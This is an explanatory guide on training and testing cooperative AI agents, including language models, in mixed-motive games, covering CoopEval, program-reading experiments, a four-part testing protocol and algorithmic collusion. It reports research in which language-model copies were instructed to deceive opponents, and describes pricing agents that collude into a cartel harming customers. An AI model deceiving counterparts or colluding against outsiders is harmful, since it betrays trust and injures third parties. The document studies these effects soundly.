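A developer can get all of this in simulation, where it controls both players. Piche and colleagues' model needs other agents' advantages only during training, and afterwards it chooses its words and moves from its own observations. Two rival companies could therefore each train an agent privately without exchanging payoff data. Simulation does not remove the problem for methods such as Reciprocators, which must keep learning alongside a real rival.

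The simulated payoffs also have to resemble the real partner's, though an error in their scale does less harm under Advantage Alignment than under team reward. Tripling all of a partner's payoffs can change which outcome has the highest combined payoff, but in the Advantage Alignment formula it has the same effect as tripling β. The error still matters because Piche and colleagues found that when β is too large, agents seek bad results for themselves, which can increase the extra term.

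An error about what the partner wants is more serious. Suppose a developer assumes that suppliers always welcome large orders and trains a purchasing agent to reward good service by ordering more. A supplier short of stock would experience the larger orders as a punishment and might respond with worse service.

In Weis and colleagues' method, an agent learns only from its own rewards and its partners' moves, so it doesn't need its partners' payoffs. The developer still has to provide partners varied enough to prepare the agent for real ones. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, five probabilities are enough to describe a simple strategy, so the researchers could generate new partners at random. In a negotiation, however, choosing words at random would not produce a realistic supplier.

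## How to train and test agents that will meet other owners' agents

A developer needs realistic partners to train and test an agent. Dafoe and colleagues argued in 2020 that AI research paid too little attention to partners with mixed motives, because its most famous multi-agent results came from zero-sum games such as chess, go, two-player poker and StarCraft, which give players no reason to cooperate. They proposed a research programme, cooperative AI, to study how people and machines can make one another better off.

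### Mixed-motive research since 2020

To measure the imbalance, Dafoe and colleagues sorted papers by keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma" and compared how often different fields cited them. In machine learning and reinforcement learning papers, around 10–15% of multi-agent citations were to games of pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics papers and 4% in other multi-agent papers. Sorting by keyword is rough, and these figures don't show how rarely AI researchers cited mixed-motive games. A better argument is that pure conflict is unusual. If two players have two moves each and rank the four outcomes, there are 144 distinct games, and the great majority contain some common interest.

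Researchers now study mixed-motive games much more, with suites such as Melting Pot and SocialJax and a 2024 contest for language models called Concordia. The scores that developers advertise have changed less. In April 2026, *CoopEval* reviewed hundreds of benchmarks on three popular leaderboards and found only two that concerned multi-agent systems.

### Four mechanisms for language models

*CoopEval*, a benchmark from the 2026 ICML conference, tests whether language models cooperate when a designer changes the circumstances of a game and leaves the models' objectives alone. The researchers told every model to maximise its own points in four games:

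- The Prisoner's Dilemma has payoffs of 3 for temptation, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for a lone cooperator.
- The Traveler's Dilemma follows the rules described earlier, but players choose numbers from 2 to 5.
- In the Public Goods game, three players each keep or contribute 1 point. The game multiplies the contributions by 1.5 and divides the result equally. A contributor gets back only half of what it gives, but everyone earns 1.5 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does.
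- In the Trust Game, an investor who has already given a partner $1 decides whether to add another $4. The partner's business quadruples the money, and the partner decides at the same time whether to share the proceeds equally.

If the investor adds the $4 and the partner shares, each gets $10. If the partner keeps everything, it gets $20 and the investor gets nothing. The total is $20 either way, so training both agents on the total teaches the investor to invest but gives the partner no reason to share. Two team-trained agents could leave the investor's owner with nothing, although not investing would have guaranteed at least $4.

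The researchers compared four mechanisms:

- With repetition, the same players meet again with a probability of 0.8 after each round and can see the last three rounds.
- With reputation, players change partners every round and can see the new partner's recent record. In one version, they also see how that partner's earlier partners behaved with others.
- With mediation, a player can let a mediator choose its move. The mediator's plan is public and depends on who else has delegated.
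- With contracts, players agree on payments that depend on their moves.

For mediation and contracts, the models write the proposals themselves, vote on them and then decide whether to accept the winner.

A mediator makes conditional cooperation possible in a single round. Suppose that in the Prisoner's Dilemma it cooperates for both players if both delegate to it, but defects for a player who delegates alone. If Column delegates, Row gets 2 by delegating too, 1 by defecting itself and 0 by cooperating itself. If Column does not delegate, Row gets the same payoff from delegating as from defecting. Row therefore never does worse by delegating.

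Rational players can provably sustain mutual cooperation in these games under any of the four mechanisms, provided that repeated play is likely enough to continue and players with changing partners can see enough of past play. But mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, so the theorem does not predict what models will do.

The experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. These models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may behave differently. The table rescales average payoffs so that 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates fully.

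| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust Game | Public Goods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 6% | 9% | 3% | 7% |
| Reputation, including partners' partners | 36% | 2% | 43% | 10% | 23% |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 41% | 4% | 67% | 17% | 32% |
| Repetition | 77% | 36% | 89% | 33% | 59% |
| Mediation | 83% | 67% | 81% | 47% | 70% |
| Contracts | 84% | 71% | 78% | 88% | 80% |

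Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. Repeating the game worked well in the Prisoner's Dilemma but much less well with three players, where contracts did best. The Trust Game scores show only how often the investor invested, because the players' total payoff does not depend on whether the partner shares.

Reputation was the least effective mechanism. The models usually defected against partners that had just defected, but they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record, so a good record brought an agent little benefit. The models also cooperated less when further rounds were more likely, although this should have made a good reputation more valuable. The researchers left the models to interpret the records, so a system that labels behaviour as good or bad might work better.

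Owners might respond to such results by switching to the models that score best. The researchers simulated this by starting with equal shares of the six models and repeatedly increasing the share of those that earned more. The group ended up with at least 99% of the possible gain under repetition, mediation or contracts, compared with 2% under no mechanism. The method could not handle reputation, because an agent's score under that mechanism depends on the whole population.

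This is encouraging, because under these three mechanisms owners who choose selfishly favour cooperative models. But the simulated owners could choose only among six existing models, none of which had been trained to exploit the others. The experiments also assumed that nobody could break a contract.

A high group average can also hide a bad result for one owner. In the Public Goods game with contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have got if everyone had defected, while Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78. Claude's result varied widely across the three repetitions, but the researchers describe the model as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

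### Models that read each other's programs

Mediation and contracts need someone to enforce them. Owners could instead exchange programs, as in the program equilibrium described earlier. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether language models can understand and respond to such programs.

The researchers first gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked the models to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time. It was still right 84% of the time after the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, so it did not depend on recognising the names of famous strategies.

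An owner would need more than this test, which counts both tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation as cooperative even though they treat a defector very differently. An error rate of one in eight would also be costly if each mistake ended a profitable relationship.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had the model Kimi-K2 write programs for Coins and for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each program could read its opponent's code while playing. After each ten-round game, the model received the opponent's program and could rewrite its own. The researchers told some copies of the model only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped.

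The deceptive copies did not do much better than their opponents, and the cooperative copies lost only a moderate amount to the other two types. In a simulated population where the more successful types spread, the plain payoff maximisers took over in Coins, while in the Prisoner's Dilemma either the cooperative or the deceptive type could survive, depending on the starting mix.

Being able to read code therefore didn't guarantee cooperation. It is also unclear how much this ability contributed, because the programs examined their opponents' code most in the first game and then relied more on the history of play. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler and ended up close to tit-for-tat, which doesn't need access to code.

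### A four-part test

An owner can test whether an agent is ready to meet other owners' agents by pairing it with four kinds of co-player. The developer should first stop training the agent, then score every match in the original payoffs.

| Co-player | Weakness the test catches | Earlier example |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the agent | It fails to cooperate even with its own type | Own-reward agents in Coins |
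| Defectors | It keeps giving to partners that only take | Team-trained agents in Coins |
| Strangers willing to cooperate | It depends on the habits of its training partners | Self-play agents cooking with people |
| A learner trained to exploit it | It has a weakness that fixed partners do not find | GPT-OSS-120B in Trust-and-Split |

An agent can pass three of these tests and fail the fourth, as the next table shows for simple strategies in a long Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The stranger plays tit-for-tat but opens with a defection, and the learner has found the strategy that earns it the most. The figures are the tested agent's average payoffs per round.

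| Tested agent | Copy of itself | Defector | Stranger | Trained learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Always defects | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 3 | 1 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Defects only after two defections in a row | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |

The last agent does best in the first three tests. But the learner learns that it can defect every other round without being punished, which gives it 4 per round and leaves the agent with 1.5. Tit-for-tat resists the learner but gets stuck in alternating retaliation with the stranger.

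The developer can use Lerer and Peysakhovich's safety measure for the match with defectors. Strangers should come from other developers or separate training runs, and the agent should not meet them before the test. The learner should get several attempts and about as much training as a real adversary could carry out. Even then, its failure to exploit the agent would not prove that the agent is safe. If the agent will keep learning after deployment, the learner should face a version that also keeps learning, since DUOS exploited learning agents by changing its own policy as they adapted.

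Dafoe and colleagues distinguish the perspective of an individual, who wants to do well among others, from that of a planner, who wants the whole population to do well. Critics of team reward tend to take the individual's perspective, and its defenders the planner's. A developer can address both by reporting the agent's own payoff and the group's total for each test.

The developer should also avoid averaging the test results into a single score. The Melting Pot contest ranked entries from 23 teams by such an average. *Beyond the high score* analyses the results using the organisers' notes on which scenarios required abilities such as reciprocity, forgiveness or following conventions. Its statistical model estimates how likely each entry was to have each ability, and how well the entry did when a scenario required none of them.

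The highest-scoring entries outperformed the others mainly in scenarios that required none of these abilities. Some lower-scoring entries seemed better at reciprocity and following conventions. The winner used hand-written rules for particular games. The top entries may therefore have won through general competence, or by concentrating on scenarios where cooperation did not matter.

The estimates are uncertain because only a few scenarios required some of the abilities. The researchers also dropped duplicate requirements and those that weren't associated with lower scores, which left seven of the original sixteen. Still, the contest shows why developers should publish separate results for scenarios that require cooperation.

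### When cooperation between agents creates a cartel

These tests measure what happens to the players, but cooperation can also harm people outside the game. Suppose two rival sellers use software agents to set the price of a product that costs 4 to make. Eighty customers value it at 12 and twenty at 8. Each agent can charge 10 or 7. Each customer buys one unit from the cheaper seller if it is worth the price to them. If the prices match, the buyers divide equally between the sellers.

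| Seller A's price | Seller B's price | A's profit | B's profit | Summed profit | Customers' gain | Total for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 240 | 240 | 480 | 160 | 640 |
| 10 | 7 | 0 | 300 | 300 | 420 | 720 |
| 7 | 10 | 300 | 0 | 300 | 420 | 720 |
| 7 | 7 | 150 | 150 | 300 | 420 | 720 |

For the sellers, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating means charging 10. Agents that maximise their own profit both charge 7. Agents trained on their summed profit do best when both charge 10, which raises the sellers' joint profit by 180 but costs customers 260. The combined gain of sellers and customers falls by 80 because twenty customers no longer buy a product that they value at more than it costs to make. If the agents were trained on a sum that included the customers' gain, they would have no reason to form this cartel.

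Conditional cooperation does not avoid the problem. A seller facing a tit-for-tat rival earns 240 per round by keeping its price at 10. Undercutting the rival would earn 300 once and then provoke retaliation, so a selfish seller does best to keep its price at 10 if the chance of another round is at least 0.4. A pricing agent that plays tit-for-tat could do very well in the four-part test and still help to run a cartel.

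Dafoe and colleagues cite arguments from economics and law that pricing algorithms may increase the risk of collusion even if firms do not communicate. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper, 2025) reports a similar effect in a simulated auction. Two oil refineries bid for 15,000 pollution permits in five batches. The higher bidder won each batch and paid the amount the other had bid.

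| Bidders | Average price per permit |
|---|---|
| Non-learning agents that bid what each batch was worth to them | About $750 |
| Learners rewarded for their own profit | $100 |
| Learners rewarded for summed profit | $0 |
| Learners rewarded for their own profit and the other's losses | About $550 |

The learners trained on summed profit drove the price of permits to zero without exchanging messages. They could see only how many permits each had won. The number of permits was fixed, so the cost fell on the seller and the limit on pollution stayed the same.

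Learners trained on their own profit also paid far less than the simple bidders, so avoiding team reward is not enough to ensure competitive prices. But Ng and colleagues used the same random seed throughout and tested only two simple learners. They showed that shared reward can produce collusion in an auction, but did not measure how often pricing software colludes in real markets.

Dafoe and colleagues expect widespread improvements in cooperation to do more good than harm, because cooperators gain directly and harm to outsiders is a side effect. In the pricing example, however, the harm is larger than the gain. They acknowledge that it is an open question when this happens, and note that societies forbid some forms of cooperation, including price-fixing. A developer of pricing agents should therefore record what customers gain or lose in each test and compare the agents' prices with those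 that competing sellers would charge.

### Matching the method to the setting

If one owner controls every agent and their behaviour harms nobody outside the group, team reward is the simplest method. An owner that replaces its agents gradually still needs to test them with agents they did not train with, because old and new versions will have to work together. A fleet that also meets outsiders can use team reward for its own members and conditional cooperation with everyone else. Its agents then need a reliable way to recognise one another, such as a cryptographic signature, so that an outsider cannot pose as a member.

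Owners who can enforce a contract can let each agent keep its own objective. In *CoopEval*, one well-designed proposal was often enough to get every model to cooperate, so language models may be able to draft the terms. Each owner should still check that its agent gains from the deal. If what one party gives up has little value to the other, payments may not work, but a mediator still could.

When two owners' agents meet repeatedly and neither knows which meeting will be the last, each owner can use conditional cooperation, either built from learned policies or trained through opponent shaping. The most important test is against a trained learner, because a long relationship gives a partner time to find weaknesses. In larger groups, owners may need a mediator or a contract even if they expect to meet again, because repetition worked poorly in the Public Goods game.

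Cooperation is hardest to achieve between strangers that meet only once. Team reward can still help in a Stag Hunt, but not against a selfish stranger in a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma. A developer with most of the market could give all its agents some concern for the other side. Otherwise, the agents need an outside mechanism to help them cooperate. Mediation is the most promising option for agents that cannot exchange payments, while reputation has so far worked poorly for language models.

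A navigation app could mediate between the two self-driving cars that choose between a motorway and a beachfront road. If both cars let the app decide, it tosses a coin and sends one car down each road, which gives each an expected payoff of 4. If only one car lets it decide, the app sends that car to the motorway. A car that refuses to use the app then gets at most 3, so both owners have a selfish reason to use it even for a single trip, as long as neither car can change course after the coin toss.
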